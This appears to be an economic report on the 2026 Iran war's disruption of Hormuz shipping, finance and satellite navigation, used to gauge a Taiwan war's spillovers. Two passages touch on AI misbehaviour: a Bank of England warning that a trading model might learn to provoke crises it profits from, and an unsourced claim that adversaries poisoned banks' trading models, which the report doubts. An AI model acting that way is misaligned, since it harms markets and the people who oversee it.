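Nobody has a complete count of the ships that crossed the Strait of Hormuz in 2026. The analytics firm Kpler publishes daily figures, but they omit ships that switch off their transponders, which broadcast a ship's identity and position by radio (Al-Monitor, *Strait of Hormuz commodity vessel transits stay in single digits, data shows*, 2026). UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British monitoring centre, adds crossings that the US Navy reports having assisted, but it can't verify them (Schuler, *Gulf Oil Exports Recover as Hormuz Shipping Struggles*, 2026). The figures below therefore do not form a single series.

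| Period | Crossings a day | Ships in the count |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 average | 138 | All vessels |
| 1 to about 20 March | 5 or 6 | Cargo ships over 10,000 deadweight tons |
| 24 August | 2 | Commodity ships with transponders on |
| One week in early November | 44 | Ships with transponders on, plus US-assisted ships |
| 22 to 25 November | 32 | US-assisted ships only |
| 22 to 25 November | Fewer than 1 | Unassisted ships over 1,000 deadweight tons with transponders on |

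The August figure is misleading on its own. Both ships were entering the Gulf, so ships with their transponders on carried no oil out that day. Yet MarineLink's *Strait of Hormuz Commodity Vessel Transits at Three-Month Low* (2026) reports that the tracking firm Vortexa provisionally estimated that about 5 million barrels of oil crossed the strait that day. At the start of December, visible traffic was still only 6 per cent of its pre-war level, according to EconoTimes' *Hormuz Transponder-Visible Crossings Fall to 6% of Prewar Baseline* (2026).

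In the early weeks, diplomacy also affected which ships could pass. The Lloyd's Market Association believed that over 60 per cent of the ships crossing in March had a link to Iran or had negotiated its consent. The disruption affected about 20,000 sailors, and at least 11 people had died by 23 March.

UKMTO recorded about ten attacks a month before October, more than 30 in October and at least 22 in the first three weeks of November. The true numbers are higher, because most ships that were attacked in the autumn declined to report it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Attacks on shipping near Strait of Hormuz hit wartime high in October* (2026).

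More than 26 tankers a day passed through the Strait of Hormuz in the first 19 days of November, according to the Vortexa data in UA.News' *More than 26 tankers passed Hormuz daily*. If that rate held until the 26th, tankers made about 680 crossings in the period when the Joint Maritime Information Center counted 17 tankers struck, or roughly one strike for every 40 crossings. Unreported attacks would make the risk higher, and crossings that Vortexa missed would make it lower.

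An insurer needs to charge at least

premium = chance of a strike × share of the ship's value lost in a strike

Many of the ships struck continued their voyages. If an average strike costs a fifth of the ship's value, the premium must be at least 0.5 per cent, plus something for uncertainty and profit. Insurers can sell cover at that level of danger, but sailors may still refuse to go. In mid-November an attack disabled the gas tanker *Tara Gas*, and a second strike the next day forced the crew to abandon it, with one sailor missing, according to Gulf News' *Burning LPG tanker, missing crew, armed skiffs* (2026).

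### How the oil got out

By October, oil exports had recovered far more than ship traffic. According to International Energy Agency (IEA) figures reported by Schuler, Gulf producers other than Oman exported 18.4 million barrels a day that month, 26 per cent less than before the war. Crude exports had recovered to 82 per cent of their pre-war volume. Ship traffic in early November was still about 65 per cent below normal.

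Pipelines explain part of the gap. In mid-October Kpler put the flow through the strait at 11.9 million barrels a day, according to The National's *IMF cuts 2026 growth forecasts for Gulf economies* (2026). Subtracting this from the IEA's figure suggests that about a third of the exports took other routes, mainly the pipelines to Yanbu on the Red Sea and Fujairah on the Gulf of Oman. This estimate is rough because the two organisations measure differently, but it fits the American officials' claim that protected convoys carried about two-thirds of the Gulf's exports in November.

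Tanker owners also limited how many ships had to enter the danger zone. One tanker would carry crude out through the strait, pump it into another tanker waiting outside, and go back for more. Iran tried to stop this in August by blacklisting 45 tankers and threatening any ship that exchanged cargo with them. Because Iran was targeting supertankers, exporters moved more crude in smaller ships that hold up to 800,000 barrels. Three of these are needed to carry a supertanker's two million barrels. The rest of the gap between oil and traffic is presumably due to container ships, grain carriers and other vessels that have not returned.

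These methods were expensive. Freight rates for crude from the Middle East to Asia were near record levels in November. Some of the smaller tankers had previously carried diesel and petrol, and exports of refined products were about half their pre-war level. Diesel in Europe cost nearly $180 a barrel, 77 per cent more than before the war. Crude had fallen from an October peak of $136 to about $93. IEA members still planned to make another 71 million barrels of emergency stocks available by the end of February.

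Adaptation on this scale depended on a navy that could protect tankers against a much weaker enemy, pipelines that mostly kept working, and insurers that were still in business. A war between the United States and China could remove the naval protection and the insurers at the same time.

### What the war cost other countries

The IMF revised its forecasts twice as the war went on. In April, Gourinchas (2026) set out three scenarios in *War Darkens Global Economic Outlook and Reshapes Policy Priorities* and wrote that the IMF would have raised its growth forecast to 3.4 per cent without the war. Quartz (2026) reports the July revision, and *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (Global Times, 2026) reports the October one.

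| IMF forecast for 2026 | World growth | World inflation |
|---|---|---|
| April, short war | 3.1% | 4.4% |
| April, adverse scenario | 2.5% | 5.4% |
| April, severe scenario | 2.0% | Above 6% |
| July | 3.0% | 4.7% |
| October | 3.1% | 4.7% |

The war lasted much longer than the April forecast assumed, but expected growth returned to its initial level. The IMF estimated in October that closing the strait would have cut world growth by 0.9 percentage points if nobody had adapted. Rerouted exports, extra production elsewhere, oil from storage and lower oil use reduced that to about 0.3 points. Bloomberg estimates that a war over Taiwan would reduce world output by 9.6 per cent, about thirty times the 0.3-point loss.

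AI investment also supported the total. Business Standard's *AI investment props up global growth, but war, debt threaten outlook* (2026) reports that this investment led the IMF to upgrade its forecasts for countries that supply AI hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia and Mexico. A war that cut off Taiwan's chips would probably remove this support.

Several Gulf economies faced much larger losses than the world average. The IMF expected output to fall by 16.7 per cent in Kuwait, 16 per cent in Iraq, 15.6 per cent in Qatar and 11.3 per cent in Bahrain. It expected smaller falls of 7.6 per cent in Iran, even though Iran was fighting the war, and 3.3 per cent in Saudi Arabia, which had other export routes. Iranian attacks also damaged energy plants in the Gulf, so the closure of the strait does not account for all of these losses.

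Farther away, poor countries that import energy and sell nothing to the AI industry were the worst placed. They faced higher import bills, weaker currencies and falling real incomes, and some also stood to lose remittances from migrant workers in the Gulf. In October refined fuels still cost 70 to 95 per cent more than before the war, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *IMF upgrades 2026 growth forecast but warns of ‘split’ outlook* (2026).

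The UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, reached a similar conclusion in a report that Arab News' *Strait of Hormuz reopens* (2026) covered on 2 July. It expected the most vulnerable economies to have a longer, costlier and more uneven recovery than others. UNCTAD wrote as though the disruption had ended after about 100 days. The ceasefire collapsed the following week, so its warning was probably too mild.

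### The Taiwan Strait compared

The Taiwan Strait carries more trade by value than the Strait of Hormuz. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2024 that about $2.45 trillion of goods passed through the Taiwan Strait in 2022, more than a fifth of the world's seaborne trade. Kpler's figures imply that about 17 million barrels of oil a day went through Hormuz before the Iran war. At the average 2025 price of about $68 a barrel, that oil would be worth about $420 billion a year. Gas and other goods would add to this, but probably not enough to match the Taiwan Strait's total.

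However, the value of the trade passing through a strait is a poor measure of how much that trade depends on it. A ship sailing from Singapore to Japan can take a somewhat longer route east of Taiwan, whereas a tanker leaving Kuwait has to pass through the Strait of Hormuz. If a war closed only the Taiwan Strait, most through traffic could go around it. The greater losses would come from trade that begins or ends in Taiwan or China, which a detour would not help, and from the loss of war insurance on routes far from either strait.

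### Where AI comes in

AI plays a small part in this channel. Iran did not need it to disrupt shipping, and insurers wrote the five-powers clause long before AI was a military concern. Software that compares satellite images with transponder signals can help a navy find ships trying to hide, and false position signals can mislead crews, but neither requires advanced AI.

Insurance contracts distinguish between AI in a weapon and malicious software. Under The Swedish Club's terms, an owner whose ship is hit by a computer-guided missile can still claim. The club also covers losses from a computer virus used to cause harm, but only until such claims total $150 million in a year. If AI made it easy to attack the software of many ships at once, claims could reach that limit quickly.

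AI could matter most as a cause of the war. If fear of a rival's AI led the United States and China to fight, the five-powers clause would end war cover for shipowners around the world. The effect would be less clear if one country only sabotaged the other's laboratories. Courts have usually looked for physical fighting when deciding whether a war exists, so hacking a data centre probably would not end cover. A missile strike on one might, and insurers and shipowners could spend years arguing over whether it had.

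## Currencies, payments and financial markets

A war between the United States and China would make dollars scarce in countries that owe them, and the American government would decide which of those countries could borrow more. The Iran war was a mild test of this. The dollar rose and the currencies of many oil importers fell, but markets kept working. A war over Taiwan would also lower share prices worldwide, because stock markets now depend heavily on AI companies whose chips come from the island.

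### Why other countries need dollars

When a Chilean mine sells copper to a Korean factory, the two companies normally agree on a price in dollars because their own suppliers and lenders accept dollars. By common estimates, exporters price about 40 per cent of world trade in dollars, although the United States accounts for only about a tenth of world trade. In April 2025 the dollar was on one side of 89 per cent of currency trades, according to a survey by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks.

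Foreign governments and companies also borrow in dollars, because lenders charge less for such loans than for loans in a currency that might lose its value. Non-bank borrowers outside the United States owe more than $13 trillion this way. Central banks keep reserves of foreign money as a buffer, mostly in government bonds that they can sell quickly. Dollars made up 57.1 per cent of the world's foreign currency reserves in the first quarter of 2026, according to IMF data in Econbrowser's *US Dollar Reserves, US-Iran War +1 Month*.

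### How a distant war makes debts grow

When a war starts, several groups want dollars at once. Investors sell assets in smaller countries and move the money to the United States. Importers need more dollars because oil and freight cost more. Borrowers whose lenders refuse to renew a dollar loan have to buy dollars to repay it. They all sell local currencies to get those dollars, so the local currencies fall.

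Suppose a country's GDP is worth $100 billion and its government and companies owe $40 billion, or 40 per cent of GDP. The currency then loses a fifth of its dollar value. If GDP in local money has not changed, it is now worth $80 billion, but the debt is still $40 billion, which is 50 per cent of GDP. In general:

new debt ratio = old debt ratio ÷ (1 − share of the currency's dollar value lost)

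After the currency falls, each dollar of interest costs 25 per cent more in local money, even though borrowers have taken on no new debt. A copper exporter can bear this because it earns dollars, but a power company that borrowed dollars and bills households in local money may go bankrupt. Lenders who see that coming will try to withdraw their money before others do, which pushes the currency down further.

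A central bank facing a falling currency can raise interest rates, which hurts local borrowers, or accept the weaker currency and more expensive imports. It can also sell reserves, as Turkey did in the first weeks of the Iran war, according to Chatham House's *Dollar dominance is surviving the Iran war* (2026). Turkey's central bank sold American bonds and used the dollars to support the lira because it feared that a steep fall would raise inflation and make Turks rush to move their savings into dollars.

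In its April 2026 financial stability report, the IMF found that foreign investors had pulled money out of emerging markets faster than after other recent geopolitical shocks, such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Currencies of countries that rely heavily on imported oil generally fell the most. Much of the money had arrived through carry trades, in which an investor borrows where interest rates are low and lends where they are high. Someone who borrows dollars at 4 per cent and lends in Brazil at 10 per cent earns 6 per cent a year, but a 6 per cent fall in the Brazilian currency wipes out that profit. Investors in these trades therefore tend to withdraw their money early and at the same time.

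A government that can't borrow abroad turns to its domestic banks, which ties the banks' survival to the government's. In the weakest emerging economies, local-currency government debt rose from 15 per cent of banks' assets before the pandemic to 20 per cent in 2025. The IMF simulated a 40 per cent loss on banks' holdings of this debt and found that the banking system would need new capital in nearly half of the emerging economies with low credit ratings or none.

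### Who can borrow from the Federal Reserve

A swap line lets a foreign central bank get dollars without selling its reserves. Suppose German banks urgently need $10 billion. The European Central Bank (ECB) exchanges euros for that amount with the US Federal Reserve and lends the dollars to the German banks. A week later the two central banks reverse the exchange at the original rate, and the ECB pays interest. The Fed takes no exchange-rate risk, and the ECB bears the loss if a German bank fails to repay. Because the Fed can create dollars, it can lend as many as the crisis requires.

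Bove (2026) reports in *Trump turned the dollar into a foreign policy tool* that only the central banks of Canada, Japan, the euro area, Britain and Switzerland have permanent swap lines with the Fed. In 2008 and 2020 the Fed opened temporary lines to other countries, including Brazil, Mexico and South Korea, but not to India, Indonesia, Turkey or South Africa. Since 2020 it has also let many central banks borrow dollars overnight against American bonds they own, which helps countries with large reserves. Poorer countries mostly have to ask the IMF, which usually sets conditions and takes weeks to lend.

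US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told senators on 22 April that several allies in the Gulf and Asia had asked for swap lines to deal with the effects of the Iran war (Lawder, 2026). He defended the idea partly as a matter of American self-interest, saying that swap lines "prevent the sale of the U.S. assets in a disorderly way" (quoted in Treasury & Risk, 2026). Turkey's bond sales are an example of what he meant. A country that cannot borrow dollars sells American bonds to get them, which raises the interest the American government has to pay.

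Several of the countries asking were rich, and Bessent said that many held more dollars than some major economies with permanent lines (Profit, 2026). The United Arab Emirates also had leverage. Its officials had raised the possibility of using China's currency if they ran short of dollars, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Ma (2026). The Emirates still had no agreement by mid-June.

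Bove also reports that economists at the Peterson Institute, an American research organisation, warn against giving swap lines to Washington's friends instead of to whoever threatens the stability of dollar markets. They say foreigners would then see dollars as risky to depend on and hold fewer of them. They want politically motivated swaps to come only from a Treasury fund of nearly $220 billion, which the government used in 2025 to promise Argentina $20 billion. That would protect the Fed's independence, but the fund is only about half the size of the Fed's swap-line lending at its 2020 peak. In a war with China, Washington could make access to dollars conditional on joining its sanctions, and a neutral country in urgent need would find it hard to refuse.

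Countries can also arrange swaps without the United States. The National's *UAE and Egypt renew Dh5bn currency swap deal to enhance economic development* (2026) describes the Emirates' agreements with China, Turkey, Bahrain and Egypt. The Egyptian one is worth $1.36 billion, enough to pay for about six months of Egypt's imports from the Emirates at the 2025 rate. It helps the two countries trade with each other, but to repay a dollar loan with the dirhams, Egypt would first have to find someone to sell it dollars.

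### When the country that issues the dollar is fighting

Britain was both a belligerent and the world's main banker in 1914, and it rescued the payment system because its own firms relied on it. In a war with China, the United States would have a similar motive to protect the payment system, but it could also use the system as a weapon, and it has far more practice at this than Britain had.

One such weapon is freezing reserves. A central bank that owns American bonds holds them through a custodian, such as the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. If the US government forbids the custodian to follow the owner's instructions, the owner still has legal title but cannot sell the bonds or spend the interest. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union and their allies froze about $300 billion of Russia's reserves in this way, roughly half of the total. Most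 of the frozen money was in Europe, so switching from dollars to euros had not protected Russia. Russia could still use its gold, which was in its own vaults, and its renminbi, China's currency.

China has more than $3 trillion in reserves, including roughly $700 billion recorded as American government bonds in late 2025. It could sell those bonds before a war to prevent Washington from freezing them. A sudden sale would raise interest rates worldwide, but the Fed could absorb it by buying the bonds, as it did when it bought more than $1 trillion of government bonds within about two months in 2020. China could answer a freeze by seizing factories, shares and bank deposits that American companies own in China. These mutual claims give both governments a reason to avoid financial war, though a weaker one once they are fighting. Third countries would lose money too. A bank in Singapore, for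 example, might not get its dollars back from a Chinese borrower whose accounts Washington had frozen.

Washington can also force foreign banks to take sides. A bank in Nairobi usually makes dollar payments through an account at an American bank. American officials can cut off that access for any foreign bank that deals with an enemy, even if the bank has broken no law at home. On 28 August 2026 the US Treasury suspended dollar transactions at the Emirati branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian bank, over alleged ties with Iran, according to Anews' *UAE, Egypt renew currency swap deal* (2026). Two days later the Egyptian and Emirati central banks said they would work together to get the branches fully operating again. Few banks do enough business with Iran to hesitate over such a threat. But China is the largest trading partner of more than a hundred countries, and in a war between China and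 the United States, their banks would lose important customers whichever side they chose.

Banks that chose China could use its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which settles payments in renminbi. In a war, CIPS could keep some trade with China going, but it could not replace the dollar system for everyone else. It handled about 175 trillion yuan ($24 trillion) in 2024, some 43 per cent more than the year before. That is roughly $100 billion per working day, while CHIPS, a private clearing system in New York, settles about $1.8 trillion a day in dollars. Many banks also still send their CIPS payment instructions through Swift, a Belgian messaging network that must obey European sanctions. A Kenyan exporter paid in renminbi can spend it on Chinese machinery, but China's limits on moving money abroad make it harder to use for anything else.

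The best-known estimate of what sanctions on China would cost comes from a 2023 study by the Atlantic Council and Rhodium Group. Magnier's *Sanctions against China in case of a Taiwan war* reports it as a $3 trillion toll on the world economy if the G7 countries imposed full sanctions. The study counted the trade and financial flows that sanctions would put at risk of disruption, which is not the same as lost output, because some payments would be rerouted. It also predicted that Western governments would struggle to agree on sanctions, since China's economy is ten times the size of Russia's and much more connected to the rest of the world. In 2022 those governments exempted most energy payments from their sanctions on Russia. They would probably exempt far more trade with China, at least at first.

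### Whether war would strengthen the dollar

Those who expect the dollar to rise in a war between major powers argue that frightened investors need somewhere to put their money, and nothing else is as easy to buy and sell in huge amounts as American government bonds. Borrowers with dollar debts also need dollars to repay them. Those who expect war to end the dollar's standing as the main reserve currency argue that a reserve is useless if its issuer can freeze it, so every government that might quarrel with Washington has a reason to hold something else. Both could be right because they are mostly describing different periods. A panic lasts weeks, while central banks take years to change their reserves.

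The dollar rose in the first weeks of the Iran war, as the optimists would expect. By the April ceasefire it had gained about 2 per cent against other major currencies, according to Chatham House, and had done better than the other traditional safe havens, the Swiss franc, the yen and gold (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Gulf Times' *Dollar dominance in global trade on the rise amid Mideast conflict* reports that the dollar's share of international payments sent through Swift rose from 49.2 per cent in February to 51.1 per cent in March. Part of that increase may reflect higher oil prices, since buyers pay for most oil in dollars.

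Central banks' reserves also shifted towards the dollar, whose share rose from 56.4 to 57.1 per cent in the first quarter. Econbrowser calculates that the share would have reached only 56.8 per cent if exchange rates had not changed, so nearly half of the increase came from the dollar's rise in value, not from central banks buying dollars.

American bonds did worse than the currency. Their prices fell because investors feared inflation and some foreign central banks were selling. The yield on ten-year bonds, which is the return to a new buyer, therefore rose by about 0.35 percentage points to 4.3 per cent, whereas it would have fallen if investors had rushed into them for safety. German yields rose more, by 0.45 points, so American bonds were safer only in comparison with most others.

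Analysts disagree about why the dollar rose. Elias Haddad, a strategist at the bank Brown Brothers Harriman, attributed the rise mainly to the need for dollar funding rather than demand for safety (FXStreet, 2026). Chatham House suggests that investors may have been rewarding the United States for producing its own oil, gas and weapons. BIS economists noted in March that the dollar had tended to rise with the oil price in recent years. If oil explains most of the rise, the dollar's behavior during the Iran war is weak evidence of how it would move in a war over Taiwan, in which the United States would lose its supply of advanced chips and much of its trade.

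BIS's *Annual Economic Report 2026* found that the dollar gave back part of its rise as investors became willing to take risks again, though it stayed stronger against the currencies of Asian countries, which rely on Middle Eastern energy. In *Dollar Could Be Iran War's Biggest Victim*, Howes reports that the Swedish bank Handelsbanken warned the war could erode the dollar's role as a refuge "at the margin". The warning followed only a few days of price movement after the ceasefire, which is weak evidence for a lasting change.

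A survey of reserve managers by OMFIF, a think tank for central banks, is better evidence of a slow decline. Econbrowser reports that 56 per cent planned to diversify their reserves further and that central banks were still buying gold. The European Central Bank calculated that gold made up about a fifth of the world's official reserves at the end of 2024, more than the euro, mostly because the gold price had risen so much. Gold in a country's own vault is safe from sanctions, but it can still lose value in a panic. The price fell after the Iran war began, as Khaleej Times' *Iran conflict* notes, so a central bank that had to sell in March got less than it would have in February.

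A war with China would therefore probably strengthen the dollar at first, which is the worse outcome for indebted countries. The yuan also rose during the Iran war, and by mid-April it was the only energy importer's currency to have done so. China's bond yields did not change. But few investors would treat the yuan as a refuge from a war that China was fighting on its own coast.

### Share prices that depend on Taiwan

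Seven American technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American shares, in late 2025. TSMC makes the most important chips for Nvidia and Apple, and the other five run or are building data centres full of chips that come mostly from Taiwan. If a war halved the share prices of all seven, that alone would lower the index by about 17 per cent, and other shares would fall too.

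By October 2025 the IMF considered this concentration greater than during the dot-com bubble, according to The Irish Times' *Stock market ‘concentration risk’ now higher than dot-com bubble period, IMF warns* (2025). Investors were also paying for profits that companies had not yet made. In its April 2026 report, the Fund calculated that S&P 500 earnings per share would have to grow by close to 30 per cent a year for the price-to-earnings ratio to return to its usual level by 2027 without a fall in prices.

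Pension savers in Denmark or Chile also face this risk, because American companies make up well over half of the standard world share indices. By April, rising share prices had added nearly $6 trillion to the rest of the world's net foreign wealth, mostly through American shares. Savers who lose part of that wealth spend less, so a crash in New York could reduce sales even in countries that neither make chips nor fight in the war. South Korea is also exposed through its own share market, which a few large firms dominate more than at nearly any time on record, in large part because of the boom in chip shares.

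The investment behind these prices would also stop if chip supplies stopped. By some estimates cited in the BIS report, AI-related investment added about one percentage point to American growth in 2025, and Asian suppliers earned much of the money.

Borrowed money makes a crash more dangerous. An investor who buys $100 of shares with $20 of savings and an $80 loan loses half of those savings if the price falls by 10 per cent. The lender then asks for more cash, and an investor who has none to spare must sell, which pushes the price down for everyone else. Realtid, a Swedish business newspaper, reports an example from the IMF's October 2026 stability report. In July the hedge fund Situational Awareness lost money on large, heavily leveraged bets on AI, and demands for more collateral forced it to sell.

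AI companies have borrowed heavily too. The hyperscalers, which own the biggest data centres, sold 10 per cent of the world's investment-grade bonds, up from less than 1 per cent in 2024, according to The Business Times' *IMF cites AI slowdown, spiking yields as looming global market risks*. Some also finance their own customers by investing in AI developers that promise to spend the money on the investor's cloud services. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) describes 14 such deals since 2023, with about $300 billion of investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised revenue. If Taiwan's factories stopped, the developers could not get the computing power they had ordered, the promised revenue would not arrive, and the debt that depends on it would lose value.

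The IMF has become more concerned as companies have borrowed more to fund the AI boom. In October 2025 its chief economist said that companies had paid for the boom mainly with shareholders' money, so a crash need not spread to the financial system. In April 2026 the Fund still called the danger to financial stability modest. By October 2026 it listed a fall in AI shares among the three most plausible triggers of a crisis. It also tested how banks would fare in a severe general downturn, though not a war. In that test, banks with 22 per cent of the world's banking assets fell below their required capital, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

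During the Iran war, world share prices fell 9 per cent by the end of March, about half as much as after the 1990 Gulf crisis, and then recovered strongly. The BIS gives confidence in AI spending as one likely reason. A war over Taiwan would directly damage that confidence.

### When trading programs sell together

On most exchanges, computer programs continually offer to buy a share for slightly less than they will sell it for, and they earn the difference. When prices jump, the difference may not cover the risk, so the programs offer much worse prices or stop trading. A pension fund that wants to sell can deal with another program if one withdraws, but if hundreds withdraw in the same second, the next buyer may be offering 5 per cent less. The same kind of withdrawal emptied the Strait of Hormuz in March, but trading programs can withdraw in milliseconds. On 6 May 2010, American share prices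 fell by about 9 per cent and mostly recovered within half an hour, after one large automated sale took place while programs were pulling back.

Some funds have to sell into a falling market because of a fixed rule. A fund that promises twice a share's daily return starts with, say, $100 million from investors and holds shares worth $200 million. If the share falls by 10 per cent, the fund holds $180 million of shares, but its investors' money is down to $80 million. It may now hold only $160 million, so it sells $20 million by the end of the day. For a fund with multiple *m*, the formula is:

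forced sale = *m* × (*m* − 1) × investors' money × percentage fall

With *m* = 3, the same fall forces a sale of $60 million. The IMF's April report lists these funds among the things that could worsen a fall in share prices. Realtid reports that small investors have used them to make bigger bets on AI, and that single shares now account for 28 per cent of such funds, up from 16 per cent in 2024.

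A fund like this follows a simple arithmetic rule and needs no AI. But if many traders without such a rule rely on the same few AI models and data, they could behave as though they had one. The Bank of England warned about this in *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025). It also warned that a trading model might learn that it earns more in a crisis and act in ways that make one more likely, without any person intending it. IMF economists reported in 2024 that funds run by AI replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds took more than a year. This shows that AI funds trade more, which could matter in a panic, but it doesn't show that they all sell together.

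The Iran war gives some reassurance. Trading programs were widely used in March 2026, but the IMF found that the gap between buying and selling prices had not widened much in shares, bonds or currencies. Exchanges can also stop trading. American ones pause for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls by 7 per cent and close for the day if it falls by 20 per cent. But a war between major powers would be a much larger shock, and a false report of an attack could trigger the programs as easily as a true one. People also sell in herds without software, as they did in 1914, so AI would mainly leave regulators less time to react.

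### AI-aided attacks on banks

A bank that cannot process payments also harms people who are not its customers. Other banks need its money to make their own payments, and depositors elsewhere may worry that their bank is next. In November 2023 criminals attacked the American arm of ICBC, China's largest bank, and disrupted its trades in American government bonds. Staff had to send some settlement details by messenger on a USB stick. The market coped because the attackers had hit only one firm and wanted a ransom. A state at war might attack many banks at once without seeking a ransom.

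Financial officials increasingly say that AI makes such attacks easier. Vamvakidis and Wu write that in more than 70 per cent of reported cases in 2026 in which attackers exploited a software flaw, the software maker had almost no time to fix it first. That share is more than double the share in 2021, but it does not separate out the effect of AI. They say that AI could speed up defence as well as attack. The Fund is most concerned about emerging economies, which have less money for security, and about the small number of suppliers that most banks rely on.

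According to an Atlantic Council article on financial warfare, Britain's top banking regulator expressed similar concern on 4 June about flaws that AI had exposed in banks' systems at a time of rising geopolitical tension. These public statements are better evidence that officials are worried than the private conversations about Mythos that Kempe described in April. But they are warnings from officials who want banks to spend more on defence, and they do not show how often an AI-aided attack would succeed.

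The same article makes a much stronger claim, that in March 2025 several Western financial institutions detected unusual trading which suggested that an enemy had "poisoned" their models by subtly altering the data they relied on to make their price estimates wrong. The article gives no source, names no institution and says that the details remain confidential. Unusual trading has many innocent causes, including software errors, so outsiders cannot tell whether an attack took place. Researchers have caused errors in trading models in experiments by making tiny changes to data, which shows that such an attack is possible but is not evidence that this one happened.

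The article's account of North Korea is better supported. Investigators who trace cryptocurrency payments found that hackers linked to the country stole more than $2 billion in 2025, including about $1.5 billion from one exchange, Bybit. So a poor and isolated state can already steal large sums from private firms abroad. China and the United States have far larger hacking forces, and in a war they would try to stop an enemy's payments rather than steal the money.

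## Satellites and navigation signals

A war between major powers would almost certainly disrupt satellite navigation near the fighting, including for ships and aircraft from countries outside the war. This interference ends when somebody turns off the transmitters causing it. An attack on the ground equipment of a satellite network can cut off customers in distant countries for weeks. Blowing up satellites could threaten every country's spacecraft for decades, because the fragments stay in orbit.

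### What satellites supply

Civilians rely on satellites for position, exact time, communications and images. A ship's computer calculates the ship's position from navigation signals, and a mobile phone network sets its clocks by the same signals. A wind farm with no cable nearby reports faults through a satellite dish, and grain traders use satellite images to estimate the next harvest.

Armies and civilians use many of the same satellites. GPS satellites guide both taxis and bombs, and a satellite camera that can photograph dry fields can also photograph tanks. Major General Paul Tedman, a former head of UK Space Command, told a British parliamentary hearing that 3,000 systems in an army brigade rely on space, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

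In both world wars, ships crossed oceans with a sextant, an accurate clock and paper charts, none of which an enemy could switch off from a distance. Belligerents did turn off lighthouses, and in 1940 Britain rebroadcast German radio beacon signals to mislead bomber crews, an early form of spoofing. But hardly anyone in neutral countries depended on those beacons, and telephone exchanges and power stations there did not get their time from a belligerent's satellites.

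Satellite owners can also restrict or withdraw their services. The American government deliberately made civilian GPS less accurate until May 2000, and in March 2025 it suspended Ukraine's access to some commercial satellite images. In 2022 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink internet satellites, refused a Ukrainian request to switch on coverage around Crimea. Countries outside the war have some protection against losing navigation because the United States, China, Russia and the European Union each run a global system, and a modern phone can use all four.

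### How jamming and spoofing work

Each navigation satellite broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver notes when the signal arrives and works out how far it has travelled:

*c* × (arrival time − sending time) = distance to the satellite + *c* × *b*

Here *c* is the speed of light and *b* is the error of the receiver's cheap clock. The receiver has to find four unknowns, its three coordinates and *b*, so it needs signals from four satellites. Once it knows *b*, it also knows the exact time. Light travels 300 metres in a microsecond (a millionth of a second), so even tiny timing errors put a ship in the wrong place.

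Satellite navigation signals are easy to jam because they come from about 20,000 kilometres away. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so a jammer 20 kilometres from a ship, a thousand times closer than the satellite, needs only about a millionth of the satellite's power to match its signal. A jammed receiver usually loses its position, which warns the crew. A spoofer imitates several satellites at once from a single antenna, so the receiver calculates a false position and may show no fault.

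The Earth's curve limits the reach of a transmitter on the ground. The distance to the horizon in kilometres is roughly 3.6 times the square root of the antenna's height in metres, or 36 kilometres for a 100-metre tower and about 114 for a balloon at 1,000 metres. In Scientific American's *Why ships in the Strait of Hormuz can’t trust their navigation screens*, Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas, suggests that Iran's spoofer is on a tall tower or a tethered balloon on the coast. Either could cover the strait, which is only about 34 kilometres wide at its narrowest, but a ship in the middle of the Indian Ocean would be out of range.

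### False positions in the Gulf

A spoofed ship also misleads the ships around it, because its transponder broadcasts the false position it gets from the satellite receiver. International rules require all passenger ships, and other vessels above 300 gross tons, to carry such a transponder.

Humphreys considers this the greater danger. An experienced crew whose screen shows its tanker circling on dry land knows the position is wrong and can steer by radar and eye. But the chart display also shows other ships in false places, and a supertanker needs kilometres to slow down or turn. Some crews switch off their transponders, which makes their ships harder for others to avoid.

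On 9 March, the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC, 2026) reported more than 600 disruptions to satellite navigation in 24 hours, affecting several hundred ships and other maritime assets. It advised crews to check their position against radar and landmarks. By the end of May, JMIC was still reporting consistent interference around the strait, as well as in the central Red Sea and on the approaches to the Suez Canal.

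An expert from Satellite Applications Catapult, a British technology centre, told the parliamentary hearing that jamming affected 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz in June. Far fewer ships were crossing the strait, so the figure must include ships elsewhere in the Gulf. The National also reports that 98 per cent of recorded jamming worldwide happens in the Gulf. It gives no source, and the figure is hard to believe because interference is also common in the Baltic and the Black Sea.

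Humphreys is "quite certain" that Iran is responsible for the spoofing. But the navigation expert Ramsey Faragher told Lloyd's List that neighbouring countries had switched on their own anti-drone defences and that the region was full of noise from many sources. Both can be right, since Humphreys was talking about false signals and Faragher about interference in general. Some of the disruption to neutral ships may therefore have come from third countries protecting themselves.

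Signal interference made the Strait of Hormuz more dangerous, but Bloomberg Government's *GPS Jamming Floods Strait of Hormuz, Adding to the Fog of War* (2026) names missiles and drones as the main reason that traffic collapsed.

The spoofing also began long before the war. In *She Spoofed Sea Ships by the Sea Shore*, Raymaker, Von Brock and colleagues (2026) examined transponder records from more than 367,000 vessels between late November 2024 and early February 2025. They flagged a ship if it appeared on land, moved faster than 60 knots or jumped more than 5 kilometres from its predicted course. A broken transponder can cause such errors on one ship, so they looked for places where many ships showed them at the same time. They found 31 such places, at least 22 of them with strong evidence of spoofing. The Strait of Hormuz was one of the places where spoofing persisted.

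Spoofing also occurred in the Red Sea near Sudan, where the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground after an incident in May 2025 and stayed stuck for more than five weeks. Raymaker and colleagues found the same pattern of false positions at the same spot in January, so a warning system based on their method might have alerted the crew.

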